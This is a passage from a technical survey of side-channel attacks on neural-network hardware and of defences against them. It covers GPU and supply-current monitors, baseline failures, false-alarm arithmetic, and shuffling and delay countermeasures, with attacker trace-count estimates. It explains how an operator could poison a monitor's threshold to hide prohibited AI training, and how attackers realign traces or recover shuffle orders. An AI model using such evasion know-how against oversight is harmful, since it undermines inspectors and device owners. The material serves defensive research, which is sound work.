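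*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a separate baseline for each GPU kernel. Before and after each kernel, the program launches a tiny marker that performs a memory operation ordinary GPU programs rarely use. The markers appear as spikes in the GPU's performance counters. The monitor uses these spikes to split the trace by kernel, then compares each piece with that kernel's baseline. A marker can also encode details such as the input size, which the monitor uses to select the right baseline.

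To allow for small delays, the monitor slides the two traces past each other and finds the alignment with the highest correlation. A correlation above 0.8 counts as a match, and the monitor raises an alarm only after four mismatches in a row.

Almusaddar and colleagues tested this on a Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU, and an RTX 4060, a desktop GPU. For each program, they recorded 100 normal traces and 100 traces under attack, in addition to the baseline:

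| Attack | GPU | Average detection | Average false alarms | Most false alarms for one program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a program to the attacker's code | V100 | 96% | 9% | 25% |
| Skipping layers of a neural network | V100 | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Flipping bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% | 12% |
| Slowing other programs by blocking memory | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% | 12% |

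For some programs, the monitor detected every attack without a false alarm. It did worst on a sorting program, where it detected 87% of attacks and raised false alarms in 25% of normal traces. That program's GPU kernels were so short that the monitor got fewer than 20 readings from each. A small network on a Jetson could have the same problem, because some of its GPU kernels may last only a few microseconds.

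The markers also take time. The photograph sorter's five GPU kernels would need ten markers. At NVIDIA's general figure of 5 to 15 microseconds per launch, these could add 50 to 150 microseconds to each inference. That is a small delay for a camera processing 30 frames a second, but a large network may have hundreds of GPU kernels and so need many more markers.

ShadowScope+, a hardware version of ShadowScope, adds counters to each multiprocessor and a checking unit to the GPU. In a simulator modelled on the GTX 480, a desktop card from 2010, it slowed programs by 4.6% on average, ranging from 0.4% for a sorting program to 9.2% for a small image network. In the simulation, it detected that an attacker had skipped the second layer of AlexNet, because it recorded nine pieces instead of ten.

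### Looking for undeclared work in the supply current

ShadowScope checks whether a known program runs correctly. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, asks whether a GPU is running anything besides the work its operator has declared. The study is about helping inspectors enforce agreements on AI by detecting secret training, but a manufacturer might ask the same question about a camera.

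The operator controls the software that reports telemetry, so it could send the inspector invented readings or replay old ones from permitted work, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Kimpson instead clamped a current sensor to the power supply of an H200, a large data-centre GPU. Software on the GPU can't change such a sensor's readings.

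Earlier detectors learned from examples of both training and other work. The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of GPU. But according to Kimpson, its detection rate fell to 43% for one disguise it hadn't learned.

Kimpson used a one-class model, which learns only from permitted work. In this case, that was a small language model reading prompts and generating text, plus periods when the GPU was idle. The method has three steps:

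1. Cut the recording into five-second windows and describe each with 25 features of the current's pattern, ignoring its absolute level.
2. Separate the windows by repeated random splits. An unusual window ends up on its own after only a few splits, which gives it a high score.
3. Take a second recording of permitted work and set the alarm threshold so that 95% of its windows score below it.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in total but trained the model on just under an hour of permitted work. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways.

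For continuous monitoring, a new window began every second, and an alarm started when three of five consecutive windows looked suspicious. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared work, the shortest of which lasted 5.1 seconds. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, during the 8.35 hours when the GPU was idle. It raised none while the GPU generated text, but that lasted only 28 minutes, so the true rate of false alarms during text generation could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

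The disguises also weren't designed to fool this monitor, and they didn't include the one that had caused Rahman and Tajdari the most trouble. In the most difficult case, the lowest score for a window of hidden training was 0.658, only slightly above the threshold of 0.629.

A camera that runs one network on every frame may be easier to monitor than a language model, because its normal workload is more regular. However, a sensor on a Jetson's power supply would also measure the power drawn by the CPU and memory, and Kimpson didn't test an edge device.

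### Incomplete and corrupted baselines

A baseline can fail because something is missing from it or because it includes something it shouldn't. Kimpson's baseline has two parts, the recording that trains the model and the one that sets the threshold. Errors in them have very different effects:

| Baseline | Detection of hidden training | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes | One in 8.8 hours |
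| Only text generation in both recordings | Alarms during training, but also during most other work | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Only text generation in the model's recording, but idle time added to the threshold recording | None of the 188 episodes | None |
| Some training in the threshold recording | Missed the most difficult disguise completely | Fewer than before |

With the second baseline, the monitor is useless, but the constant alarms make this obvious. With the third and fourth, the failure is easy to miss because the monitor raises few or no false alarms and appears to work well.

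The silent failures come from how the threshold is set. A model trained without idle time gives idle windows high scores. Including those windows in the threshold recording raises the threshold to 0.786, above the model's scores for hidden training.

A dishonest operator can cause the same problem with very little training. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340-window threshold recording was enough to hide the most difficult disguise. This worked because the threshold ignores the highest 5% of scores, and the 18 added windows make up 5% of the new total of 358, so they fill the entire ignored portion.

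One way to find a silent failure is to run prohibited work deliberately and check whether the alarm goes off. The working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training, while the one with the misplaced idle time flagged 0.17%. But the test work must resemble what an attacker would hide. With the 18 extra windows, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so testing with ordinary training alone would not have revealed the problem.

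For a camera, the baseline would have to include start-up, idle periods, night mode and software updates, as well as normal inference. The manufacturer should record it on a device it knows is clean, since any malware already present would become part of the baseline.

Recording a baseline in one session isn't enough either. When Kimpson used a baseline from about four minutes of text generation, it flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of the same work on other days as departures.

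### How quickly false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor checks a camera every second and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal windows. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the owner gets about 86 false alarms a day. If a real intrusion happens once a month, its alarm is one of roughly 2,600, and the owner will probably have stopped checking them by then.

Checking every inference is even more demanding. A camera that runs its network on 30 frames a second makes 2,592,000 inferences a day. At ShadowScope's average false-alarm rate for neural networks, 2% per inference, that would produce about 52,000 false alarms a day.

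Waiting for several suspicious windows helps a great deal if the errors are independent. With a 0.1% error rate, the chance that at least three of five windows are wrong is about

10 × 0.001³ = 1 in 100 million,

because there are ten ways to choose three windows out of five. That is roughly one false alarm every three years.

Errors tend to come in groups. A software update that takes ten seconds can make ten windows in a row look suspicious. Kimpson's windows also overlapped, so a disturbance lasting one second could affect five of them.

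Waiting also makes it easier to miss a short attack. *TERMon* (2026), which proposes a hardware monitor for neural networks on edge devices, distinguishes lasting changes, such as an altered model, from events that affect a single inference. A monitor can combine evidence over many inferences to detect an altered model, but it has to detect a single manipulated image from one inference.

The number of alarms also grows with the size of the fleet. If Kimpson's one alarm in 8.35 idle hours were typical, each device would produce about three a day, and a manufacturer monitoring 10,000 cameras would receive nearly 29,000 a day.

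An alarm also doesn't identify its cause. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran harmless work that the operator hadn't declared. Someone still has to find out whether an attack, a fault or an update missing from the baseline triggered the alarm.

### The dispute over performance counters

ShadowScope relies on performance counters, but researchers have argued for years about whether these can reliably reveal attacks. Most of the evidence concerns attacks on CPUs in which a spy program watches how a victim program uses the cache, a small, fast memory that programs share.

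*A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (Kosasih, 2023) reviewed 48 papers on detecting attacks with hardware performance counters. Only eight tested their detectors against attacks modified to avoid detection. Of the 39 that measured accuracy, 32 reported false alarms.

Kosasih also built a detector that correctly classified 1,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious programs, but it failed to detect attacks hidden inside a harmless program. The detector slowed a test program by 3.4% when the two could run on different processor cores, and by 51.7% when they had to share one.

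In *Can We Really Detect Cache Side-Channel Attacks by Monitoring Performance Counters?*, Kosasih, Feng and colleagues (2024) report that their disguised attack caused no statistically significant change in the performance counters. They consider detection based on these counters not yet ready for real-world use.

*From Sensors to Silicon* (2026), however, argues that counters are still useful on edge processors as one source of evidence among several. *WaitWatcher & WaitGuard* describes a CPU detector that replaces counters with processor instructions that wait for a change at a chosen memory address. It detected one family of cache attacks, including disguised versions, with more than 99.9% accuracy.

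*GPUGuard* (2019) reports detecting every case of programs competing for shared GPU resources, with 8.5% false positives. It turns on its protection only when it detects such competition. The protection slows programs by 8% to 23% during an attack and does not slow them the rest of the time, so a false alarm causes a temporary slowdown instead of an alert to the owner. For an edge device without a security team, this may be a better use of an imperfect detector than sending alerts.

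Such detectors would probably miss TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, because its empty loop produces little for them to count. Kim and colleagues suggest that a defender would need new indicators, such as repeated launches of tiny jobs of a fixed length, which are rare in normal programs. A baseline of the network's run time might also help, because the spy's turns on the GPU delay each inference.

These doubts apply less to ShadowScope's main purpose, because checking whether one known program behaves as expected is easier than recognising every possible spy program. Even so, counters vary between runs, and other programs can affect them. When Almusaddar and colleagues ran three copies of a simple addition program alongside AlexNet, the similarity between AlexNet's traces and the baseline fell from 0.98 to 0.90. They say this could cause more false alarms.

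Monitoring can also create a new leak. Almusaddar and colleagues acknowledge that giving software access to GPU counters exposes them to attackers. A safer design would let one protected program read the counters and report only whether there is an alarm. The hardware version is safer still, because the readings never have to leave the GPU. Detailed recordings of supply current also need protection, since an attacker who steals them gets a trace without attaching a probe.

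### Tests on edge devices

The most successful test on a small device used a microcontroller, not an edge GPU. Paul and Zuzak (2025), in *Michscan*, recorded the power draw of an ARM Cortex-M4 running four small networks, then altered the networks in three ways, including retraining them on bad data. Their monitor compared new power traces with this baseline and needed five inferences to detect a change. Across 1,600 test cases, it detected every alteration and raised no false alarms.

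That is a strong result, but it doesn't rule out a troublesome number of false alarms. Even if all 1,600 cases had been unaltered networks, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 0.2%, which would mean about 160 false alarms a day at one check per second. The method would also be harder to use on a Jetson, because its many parallel threads add noise.

*Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (Benda, Kurshan and Franzon, 2026) proposes placing a separate monitoring chip on top of an edge processor. Its measurements, however, came from the built-in telemetry of an L40S, a server GPU that draws up to 350 watts. Six kinds of workload, including simulated data theft and a stand-in for cryptocurrency mining, produced clearly different readings.

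Each job ran alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the monitor could detect a job hidden by normal inference. Benda and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring may miss stealthy threats. In earlier runs, other users' jobs contaminated the idle baseline, which showed the GPU as 99% busy.

*Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) ran three object detectors on a Jetson Nano with degraded images. Power stayed stable, averaging about 5.2 watts, so a simple power baseline might not reveal that someone had tampered with the camera's view. The study did not test an attack detector.

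*Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) used an external instrument to time inferences on a Jetson Orin Nano. A long pulse marked the start of each recording, but some CPU inferences lasted so long that the analysis software treated them as markers and matched the wrong measurements without reporting an error. A one-second marker, much longer than any inference, fixed this. ShadowScope and similar monitors also depend on markers, so they would need a similar safeguard.

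The Jetson's built-in power sensor limits what a monitor can detect. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), the AGX Orin's sensor resolves changes only over about 0.1 seconds, or three frames of video at 30 frames a second. It also doesn't measure the power used by the carrier board that holds the module. It might reveal a cryptocurrency mining program that runs for hours, but probably not a single skipped layer. A manufacturer would have to add a faster sensor to monitor the power use of individual inferences.

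## The case for randomised scheduling

A monitor can't detect a probe above the chip, so a device needs protection that doesn't depend on detecting the attack. Randomised scheduling changes the order or start time of operations in each inference. An attacker can still record as many traces as before, but no longer knows which operation was running at each point in a trace.

Correlation analysis compares the same moment across many traces, and relies on the device performing the same operation at that moment every time. If the device multiplies the weights in a new order each time, the readings at that moment come from different weights, and the comparison mixes them together.

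A defender can reorder many more operations in a neural network than in a cipher. AES has only 16 similar steps to shuffle, as Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues (2023) point out in *BLACKJACK*. Each output of the photograph sorter's dense layer is a sum of 2,048 products. Reordering these products does not change the sum if they are 8-bit integers, but with floating-point numbers, rounding may change the last digits, so the same image can give slightly different outputs.

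### How many more traces an attacker needs

Suppose an operation is equally likely to happen at any of p moments. At each of these moments, only one trace in p contains the operation the attacker wants. The other traces contain unrelated operations, which on average add nothing to the match between predictions and readings. The covariance therefore falls to 1/p of its old value. On a GPU, nearly all the variation in the readings is noise, which shuffling hardly changes, so the correlation falls by the same factor:

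correlation with shuffling ≈ correlation without shuffling ÷ p.

Wrong guesses also produce small correlations by chance, typically about 1 ÷ √n with n traces. The attacker needs enough traces to bring this chance level below the true correlation. If the true correlation is p times smaller, √n has to be p times larger:

traces with shuffling ≈ p² × traces without shuffling.

*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) takes the same rule from earlier work by Mangard and colleagues.

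On the Orin Nano, Horvath and colleagues needed about 300,000 traces to recover an 8-bit weight. With 16 equally likely positions, the same attack would need 256 times as many, or about 77 million. At their recording speed of roughly 3 million traces a day, that would take 26 days instead of less than two and a half hours. A defender using a noise generator would have to make the noise 16 times as strong to get the same effect.

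Larger layers offer more positions. The dense layer in that experiment had 784 inputs, which the GPU processed four at a time. Shuffling the 196 groups would raise the number of traces required to about 11.5 billion, which would take more than ten years to record.

These figures assume that the device chooses a new, unpredictable order for every inference, with all positions equally likely. They also assume that the other operations are unrelated to the attacker's prediction and that the attacker examines one moment at a time. An attacker who can work out the order can rearrange the traces and needs only the original 300,000.

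The rule may underestimate the protection for partial sums, because each partial sum depends on all the products added so far. If 16 products are added in random order, the first two are the original pair in only one of 120 inferences on average. The final sum is an exception because it is the same in any order.

In *PermuteV*, Narkthong and Xu (2025) measured the effect for a sum of 16 products. They used an FPGA to build a small processor that starts each loop at a random point and shuffles the steps in blocks of four or eight. Without shuffling, their attack needed between 22 and about 1,100 traces per weight.

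With blocks of four, recovering the first weight took about 50,000 traces instead of 213, a 235-fold increase and close to the predicted 256. The second weight, which had taken only 22 traces, could not be recovered with a million. With blocks of eight, however, the first weight took only 5,238 traces, a 25-fold increase, so the rule behind the prediction is a rough guide at best.

When Narkthong and Xu gave the attacker the true values of all earlier weights, the attack recovered 10 of the 16 weights with a block size of four and 4 of the 16 with a block size of eight. Without that help, it recovered only the first weight. Longer loops were harder to attack, and the two block sizes protected loops of 48 or more steps equally well.

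### What a developer can randomise on a commercial GPU

| Level | Example in the photograph sorter | Developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications within a neuron | 27 per output in the first convolution, 2,048 in the dense layer | Full control only in GPU kernels the developer writes |
| Neurons within a layer | 16,384 outputs in the first convolution | Partial, by rearranging the stored weights or writing GPU kernels |
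| Threads and warps | About 512 warps in the first convolution | The hardware chooses the order, but a custom GPU kernel can change which data each warp processes |
| Independent GPU kernels | None, because each layer needs the previous one | Yes, if the network has parallel branches |
| Random delays | A pause before any of the five GPU kernels | Yes |
| Whole tasks | Sorting a photograph before or after another job | Yes, within the product's deadlines |

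Shuffling the order of the multiplications protects the weights most directly, but TensorRT's GPU kernels are closed-source and run them in a fixed order. A developer would have to replace these kernels with custom ones, which might be slower.

Shuffling neurons may help less on a GPU than on a microcontroller. A microcontroller computes neurons one after another, so moving a neuron changes when it runs. A GPU computes many at once, so two neurons that swap places may still run at the same time. The number of positions in the p² rule is therefore the number of distinct time slots, which can be much smaller than the number of operations.

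The natural variation in the order of warps isn't enough, since Horvath and colleagues recovered weights despite it.

A developer could also rearrange the network's weights without changing TensorRT's code. Swapping two filters in the photograph sorter's first convolution, along with the matching weights in the second, doesn't change the network's answer. The developer could store 16 versions of the network, each with the filters rotated one place further than the last, and have the device pick one at random for each inference. Each of the second convolution's 16 input channels would then be equally likely to appear in any of the 16 positions.

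With 16-bit weights, the 16 versions would take up about 0.8 megabytes, compared with about 310 megabytes for VGG-11. The first convolution would gain much less protection because it has only three colour channels to rotate, so the rule predicts at most a ninefold increase in the traces an attacker needs. This is a serious limitation, since the attacks on Jetson modules succeeded in the first layer. None of the studies described here tested this approach.

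### Shuffling on microcontrollers

Ganesan and colleagues' BlackJack is a circuit that chooses which operation in a loop an ARM M0+ microcontroller performs next. It divides the loop into 16 bins and keeps a counter for each. Each time, it picks a bin at random, selects the next operation in that bin and advances the bin's counter, so it doesn't need to store a complete shuffled list.

The team tested the circuit's speed in a simulator. To test its security, they preloaded shuffled orders onto a real M0+. Without shuffling, the attack identified 16 weights after 30 traces. With shuffling, it still chose wrong values after 200 traces and after 1,000. A digit-reading network rebuilt from the recovered weights was right 11.7% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the original.

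Ganesan and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about 4 × 10⁷⁸ years to defeat full shuffling of one neuron's 64 weights. They assume that the attacker must try every possible order, but correlation analysis doesn't require this. Their unprotected attack needed 100 traces for a whole network. The p² rule would raise this to about 410,000 for 64 positions, which would take about seven minutes to collect at the 1,000 traces a second they assume. Even for 16 weights, the rule predicts about 7,700 traces, more than they tried.

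The case for shuffling is stronger for a large layer. The first layer of the digit-reading network has 128 neurons with 768 weights each, or 98,304 multiplications. If each multiplication were equally likely to happen at any of 98,304 moments, the rule would give about 30 years of recording at the same speed. BlackJack's bins don't quite achieve this equal probability, because the first step of a loop is always the first operation in one of the 16 bins, however long the loop is.

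Shuffling can also work without special hardware. In *Make Shuffling Great Again*, Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) implemented it in software on an ARM Cortex-M4, using a modified shuffling algorithm whose power use doesn't reveal the order. Their attack on an unprotected neuron with seven inputs succeeded after a few hundred traces. With shuffling, the attack still found the sign of the weight but failed to recover its full value after 50,000 traces.

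That is better than the 49-fold increase the rule predicts for seven positions, probably because the measurements contained little noise to begin with, so the other multiplications added noticeable variation. Puškáč and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that shuffling both neurons and multiplications in a network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons would require an attacker to collect about 47 million traces.

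The method doesn't hide the architecture. The protected traces still showed the layers, neurons and individual multiplications, and hid only the order of the multiplications.

### Shuffling combined with masking

Against masking, an attacker has to combine readings of several random shares. Shuffling makes it harder to find the moments to combine.

Dubey and colleagues built both defences into an FPGA running a network with one-bit weights. For each layer, the circuit starts at a random neuron, continues to the last one, and then returns to the beginning for the rest. This allows only 1,024 orders for 1,024 neurons, far fewer than a full shuffle. But each neuron is still equally likely to take each position, so the p² rule predicts the same increase as for a full shuffle, about a million-fold.

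The researchers calculated that increase rather than measured it. They report that the combined design resisted a joint analysis of two shares using at least 3 million traces. They also converted traces into frequencies, which can cancel the effect of shifting operations in time. A t-test on 2 million converted traces showed no significant leakage, which they attribute to the masking.

### Random delays

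A delay changes when an operation happens but not the order of operations. In *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks*, Breier, Jap and colleagues (2023) added random delays to activation functions on an ARM Cortex-M4. The delays raised the average time for ReLU from about 0.02 to 6.3 milliseconds and for tanh from 0.52 to 6.8 milliseconds. With delays, single runs of either function took from about 3 to 10 milliseconds.

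Breier and colleagues then timed 5,000 inferences with one fixed input and 5,000 with random inputs. The t-test detected a leak without the delays but not with them. However, the average times for ReLU and tanh still differed by 0.5 milliseconds, so an attacker who averaged enough timings could tell the two functions apart.

Random delays can also protect weights from correlation analysis, in principle with very little added latency. At 625 MHz, a random delay of up to 1 microsecond, averaging half a microsecond, spreads an operation over 625 clock cycles. Under the p² rule, an attacker who can't realign the traces would need about 390,000 times as many. Analysts routinely align traces before comparing them, so a single delay at the start would probably achieve little, and the developer would have to insert delays at many points in the computation.

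### Randomising how a warp reads memory

When the 32 threads of a warp read from memory, a GPU merges requests for neighbouring addresses. In a common GPU version of AES, the secret key affects which addresses the threads read, and therefore how many requests remain after merging. More requests take longer, so an attacker can test guesses about the key by timing the encryption.

*RCoal* (Kadam, Zhang and Jog) proposed dividing each warp into groups of random size with random members, and merging requests only within a group. The attacker can then no longer reliably predict the number of requests. In the paper's analysis and simulations, this made the attack 24 to 961 times harder. Turning merging off also stopped the attack, but slowed encryption by up to 178%.

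The experiment used a simulated GPU and didn't involve a neural network. An ordinary convolution reads the same addresses whatever its weights are, so it mostly lacks this leak. The study is more useful as evidence that a GPU could randomise work within a warp without losing most of its speed. A developer can't add this randomisation to an existing Jetson, because it requires changing the hardware.

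### What randomisation costs

| Study | Hardware | What it randomises | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narkthong and Xu | RISC-V processor on an FPGA | Loop steps | 4–6% more look-up tables (an FPGA's basic building blocks), almost no extra time |
| Ganesan and colleagues | ARM M0+ microcontroller, partly simulated | Loop steps, including neurons | 0.56% more time, 2.46% more chip area, 3.28% more power |
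| Puškáč and colleagues | ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller | Multiplications, in software | 4–10% more time |
| Dubey and colleagues | FPGA | Starting neuron | 16 look-up tables on top of masking, which already multiplies their number by 4.7 |
| Breier and colleagues | ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller | Delays in activation functions | About 3–11% more time, estimated for a neuron with 4,096 inputs |
| Kadam and colleagues | Simulated GPU running AES | Groups of threads within a warp | 5–28% more time |

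None of these results comes from an edge GPU running a neural network. The methods with the lowest overhead require special circuits that only a chip designer can add.

Estimates of how much software shuffling increases run time vary widely. Ganesan and colleagues found an average increase of 101% across seven networks and other models, and 271% in the worst case. Puškáč and colleagues reported a much lower figure, probably because they shuffled less often. They created one order per layer and reused it for every neuron, while the software version that Ganesan and colleagues describe creates a new order for each neuron.

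On a Jetson, random scheduling could also slow memory access. If every thread in a warp followed its own random order, the threads would often read distant addresses, and the GPU could merge fewer requests. It would probably be faster to give the whole warp the same random order and shuffle blocks of neighbouring data, as Narkthong and Xu do on their processor.

Several teams that attacked neural networks recommend some form of randomisation. Horvath and colleagues suggest shuffling the multiplications, and note that an earlier team suggested the same after attacking microcontrollers. Anwar and colleagues propose random GPU kernel scheduling, small delays and varying dummy work, but didn't test them. Their attack doesn't depend on the order of GPU kernels, so changing only that order wouldn't affect it, but delays and dummy work might.

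Horvath and colleagues describe protecting TensorRT networks as an open problem. A first test of shuffling on a Jetson could use only four positions. The p² rule predicts that this would raise the number of traces needed to attack the 8-bit weights from 300,000 to 4.8 million, which the group's equipment could record in less than two days.

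## Why randomised scheduling leaves information exposed

The four-position estimate assumes that the attacker examines one moment of the trace at a time, but better methods of analysis exist. Some information also survives any reordering, because the device still performs all the same operations and the structure of the network fixes much of their sequence.

### Layers still run in order

Each layer of the photograph sorter needs the previous layer's output, so the five GPU kernels run in the same order at every inference. Shuffling the work inside each kernel doesn't change that order, so anyone who could count the layers without shuffling can still count them.

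A network with parallel branches can run its GPU kernels in more than one order. Two independent branches of three kernels each can interleave in 20 ways, but an observer still sees the same six kernels.

A developer could also blur the boundaries between layers by splitting them into tiles. Each output of the sorter's second convolution depends on only an 8-by-8 patch of the photograph, so the device could start that convolution in one corner of the image before finishing the first elsewhere. This would require custom GPU kernels, and the small tiles might leave many cores idle.

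Individual instructions also have to wait for their inputs. *ShuffleV* (2025) describes a microprocessor that picks at random among the instructions that are ready to run. When the basic version ran a neural network, only one instruction was ready in 28.66% of cycles, so there was nothing to shuffle. The instructions that mattered most to an attacker moved by about 13 cycles in one direction and 19 in the other. However, the processor rarely went more than five cycles without shuffling.

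Parallel hardware leaves even less to reorder because it performs many calculations at once. Brosch and colleagues recommend shuffling for small accelerators that perform fewer than 15 calculations at once. A Jetson's GPU performs hundreds, although a large layer still takes many rounds.

### The totals stay the same

The photograph sorter performs the same number of multiply-adds and uses the same memory whatever order the operations run in. The heat it releases varies only slightly, with the number of bits that flip. If each inference uses 0.1 joule and the camera processes 30 frames a second, inference draws 3 watts on average, no matter when the work happens within each frame.

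Totals like these are enough to recognise many well-known networks. Patwari and colleagues relied mainly on memory use, and Zhang and colleagues on slow readings of the supply current. Shuffling within layers would not change either of these. In *Deep Neural Exposure*, Arefin and Serwadda (2021) also identified architectures from GPU power, with an accuracy between 80% and 90% in their best scenario, though not on an edge GPU. *A New Foe in GPUs* (2021) reports that an attacker who shares a GPU with a neural network can learn a few of the network's core parameters by profiling power.

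The device has to do extra work to hide the totals, and adding a random amount isn't enough. Suppose it adds between 0% and 20% to the energy of each inference. The average rises by 10%, and over one minute of video the random variation averages out to within about 0.14%, so two networks whose energy use differed by 5% still differ by about 5%. The device could always top up its energy use to match a heavier network, but it would then use that much energy all the time.

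### Adding up the possible moments

Suppose again that the operation the attacker is targeting can happen at any of p moments. An attacker who knows all of these moments can add up the readings from them in each trace. Each sum then includes the reading of that operation, whenever it ran.

The sum also contains the noise from all p moments. If the noise at each moment is independent, its variance grows p times and its standard deviation √p times, so

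correlation after combining ≈ correlation without shuffling ÷ √p,

traces after combining ≈ p × traces without shuffling.

The table applies this rule and the p² rule to the attack that needed 300,000 traces per 8-bit weight on the Orin Nano, at about 3 million traces a day:

| Positions | One moment at a time | Recording time | All moments combined | Recording time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.8 million traces | 1.6 days | 1.2 million traces | 10 hours |
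| 16 | 77 million | 26 days | 4.8 million | 1.6 days |
| 196 | 11.5 billion | 10.5 years | 59 million | 20 days |

Sixteen positions therefore protect no better against combining than four do against the simpler attack.

How well combining measurements from different moments works depends on what the device shuffles. The attacks on Jetson modules rely on predicting partial sums. If the device shuffles the multiplications within a neuron, each product is added to a different partial sum each time, so the attacker's prediction is usually wrong and combining measurements doesn't correct it. Shuffling the neurons of a dense layer leaves each neuron's partial sums intact, but the neurons all share the same inputs, so the other neurons' signals don't average out like random noise, as in the FPGA experiment by Brosch and colleagues.

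The p-fold estimate fits best where each filter has its own input channel, as in some layers of MobileNet and EfficientNet. In an ordinary convolution, combining may work even better. If the device shuffles only the image positions, every position still uses the same weight, so the attacker can predict the total number of bit flips over all positions, much as *Kraken* did for 16 registers. This total is the same in any order, so in principle the shuffling gives no protection.

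Horvath and colleagues note that processing images in larger batches might also make an attack more efficient, because it puts more partial sums into each trace, but they didn't test this.

Combining also weakens the case for shuffling on microcontrollers. In the example by Ganesan and colleagues, which shuffles 64 weights, it would cut the estimate from about 410,000 traces to roughly 6,400, or from seven minutes of recording to about six seconds. This is a rough estimate because, on a device with so little noise, the other multiplications account for a large part of it.

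### Averaging out random delays

Random delays blur a timing difference without removing it. Suppose a network takes 50 microseconds longer for one class of input than for another, and the developer adds a random delay with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond. With n runs per class, Welch's t-test reaches its usual threshold of 4.5 when

n = 2 × (4.5 × 1 ms ÷ 0.05 ms)² = 16,200.

At 30 inferences a second, collecting both classes takes 18 minutes.

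Doubling the standard deviation of the delays quadruples this time. A standard deviation of about 9 milliseconds would raise it to a day. If all delays within a range were equally likely, that range would have to be 31 milliseconds wide, almost the whole interval between two video frames.

An attacker who already knows both average times needs less data. About 4,300 timings of one unknown class, or two and a half minutes of video, are enough to identify it correctly 95% of the time.

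An attacker can learn even more from the shortest time than from the average. If delays of 0 to 3.5 milliseconds are equally likely, the shortest of 350 delays is only about 10 microseconds on average. Collecting 350 timings takes 12 seconds, which could be enough to detect the 50-microsecond difference if the device's other timing variations are small. A developer can block this method by making very short delays rare.

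Random delays protect a single event much better than a series of similar ones. With one timing, an attacker would guess the class correctly only 51% of the time. Padding every answer to the same total time is safer for a network that processes similar inputs all day.

### Realigning the traces

A delay moves part of a trace without changing its shape, so an analyst can often move it back. In static alignment, the analyst chooses a distinctive piece of one trace, finds where it best matches each of the others, and shifts them so the matches line up. In elastic alignment, the analyst tries to line up all the distinctive patterns in a trace at once.

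Horvath and colleagues used both elastic and static alignment on the Jetson modules, where the clock was unstable and thread timing varied. Elastic alignment required a lot of computation and weakened the leakage, so they used it only to find the moments when weights leaked. For the attack, they applied static alignment to the raw traces around those moments. Aligning the Jetson Nano's traces took one to two days, compared with ten days to record them.

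Deliberate delays could be longer and more frequent than the GPU's natural variations. But if the cores are idle during a delay, the analyst can spot the drop in the signal and cut that section out. Ganesan and colleagues point out that filling the delay with dummy instructions works only if the instructions look genuine.

Attackers who only want to recognise a network may not need to align the traces. A convolutional classifier applies the same filters along the whole trace, so it can find a pattern wherever it occurs. The attacker can also train the classifier on randomly shifted traces.

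Shuffling is harder to undo by realignment than delays are, because an analyst who can see each multiplication still can't tell from its shape which weight it used. Puškáč and colleagues suggest testing shuffling against Scatter, an analysis method that doesn't need precise alignment.

### How a shuffling algorithm revealed its own order

An attacker who learns the random order can undo the shuffling completely. Ganesan and colleagues did this to shuffling based on the Fisher-Yates algorithm, a standard way to shuffle a list in software.

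The algorithm works backwards through the list. At each step it draws a random number, divides it by the number of items still to be shuffled and uses the remainder to choose a position. It then swaps the item in that position with the last of the unshuffled items. Here it shuffles four weights, A to D, with positions numbered from 0:

| Step | Random number | Divisor | Remainder | Swap positions | New order |
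|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 3 and 1 | A D C B |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 and 1 | A C D B |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 and 0 | C A D B |

The division leaks information because the ARM M0+ microcontroller has no hardware divider. Its software divides by repeated shifts and subtractions, and both the time this takes and the shape of the power trace depend on the numbers being divided.

The attacker knows the divisor, because it falls by one at each step and the length of the list is visible in the trace. The duration of the division narrows down the random number, and a classifier then identifies it from the power trace. In the experiment, the classifiers were right every time from a single trace. The attacker can then repeat the swaps, put the pieces of each trace back in their original order and run the usual correlation analysis. Ganesan and colleagues conclude that software shuffling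 of this kind does not improve security.

The BlackJack circuit avoids division because four random bits are enough to select one of its 16 bins. A formal verification tool found no side-channel leaks in the circuit.

For devices that can't add a circuit, Puškáč and colleagues repaired the algorithm in *Make Shuffling Great Again*. Their version disguises the random number before the division:

1. Multiply the random number by a secret number that has no common factor with the divisor, then add a random multiple of the divisor.
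2. Divide and keep the remainder, which is now a disguised version of the true one.
3. Recover the true remainder by multiplying by a second secret number, using a method that needs only additions, doublings and subtractions.

In step 1 of the table, the random number is 9 and the divisor is 4. The device multiplies 9 by the secret number, 3, and adds the random multiple, 20, to get 47. It divides 47 by 4 and gets a remainder of 3. It then multiplies this remainder by the second secret number, also 3, to get 9, and subtracts 4 twice to get the true remainder, 1.

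The repair adds 4% to the run time of a layer with 100 neurons, and 0.49% for one with 1,000, compared with ordinary software shuffling. It also needs memory for two lists of secret numbers, each about as long as the network's largest layer.

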